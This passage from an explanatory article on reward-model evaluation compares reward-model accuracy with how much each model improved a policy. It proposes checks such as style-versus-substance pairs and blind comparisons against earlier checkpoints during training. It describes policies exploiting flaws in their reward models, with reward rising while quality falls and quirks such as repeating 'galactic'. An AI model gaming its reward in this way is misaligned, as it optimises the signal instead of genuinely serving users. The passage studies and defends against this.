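| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.329 |

The least accurate reward model trained the second-best policy. Without that reward model, the rank correlation rises to 0.90, so one model again changes the conclusion. The policy scored 0.136 before training, so two of the six reward models made it worse. Training used no KL penalty, so some of these policies may have learned to exploit flaws in their reward models that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs wouldn't reveal.

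### What a sound check would contain

To find out whether a reward model will improve a particular policy, a developer should start by testing it on that policy's own responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer measures the reward model's accuracy on those pairs. If a program already checks the final answer, the pairs should come from responses that pass. The developer can also compute the reward variance from the same samples, without human labels.

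The check also needs pairs in which style and substance conflict, so that a plain response is better than a longer, more polished one, and pairs in which the longer response is better. Separate results for the two kinds would distinguish the invented reward models. The one with random errors would score about 75% on both, while the one with length errors would score 100% when the better response was longer and 0% when it was shorter.

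These tests measure the policy before training, so they can't detect a later decline like the one in Baldo and colleagues' counselling runs, where benchmark scores fell while the reward rose. People should therefore compare new responses with ones from an earlier checkpoint periodically during training, without knowing which are which. Two hundred independent comparisons, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, are enough to detect a serious decline but not a slight one. If people start to prefer the older responses while the reward is still rising, the developer should stop the run and use the new comparisons to retrain the reward model. The raters should also read some responses in batches to catch habits like repeated use of the word "galactic".
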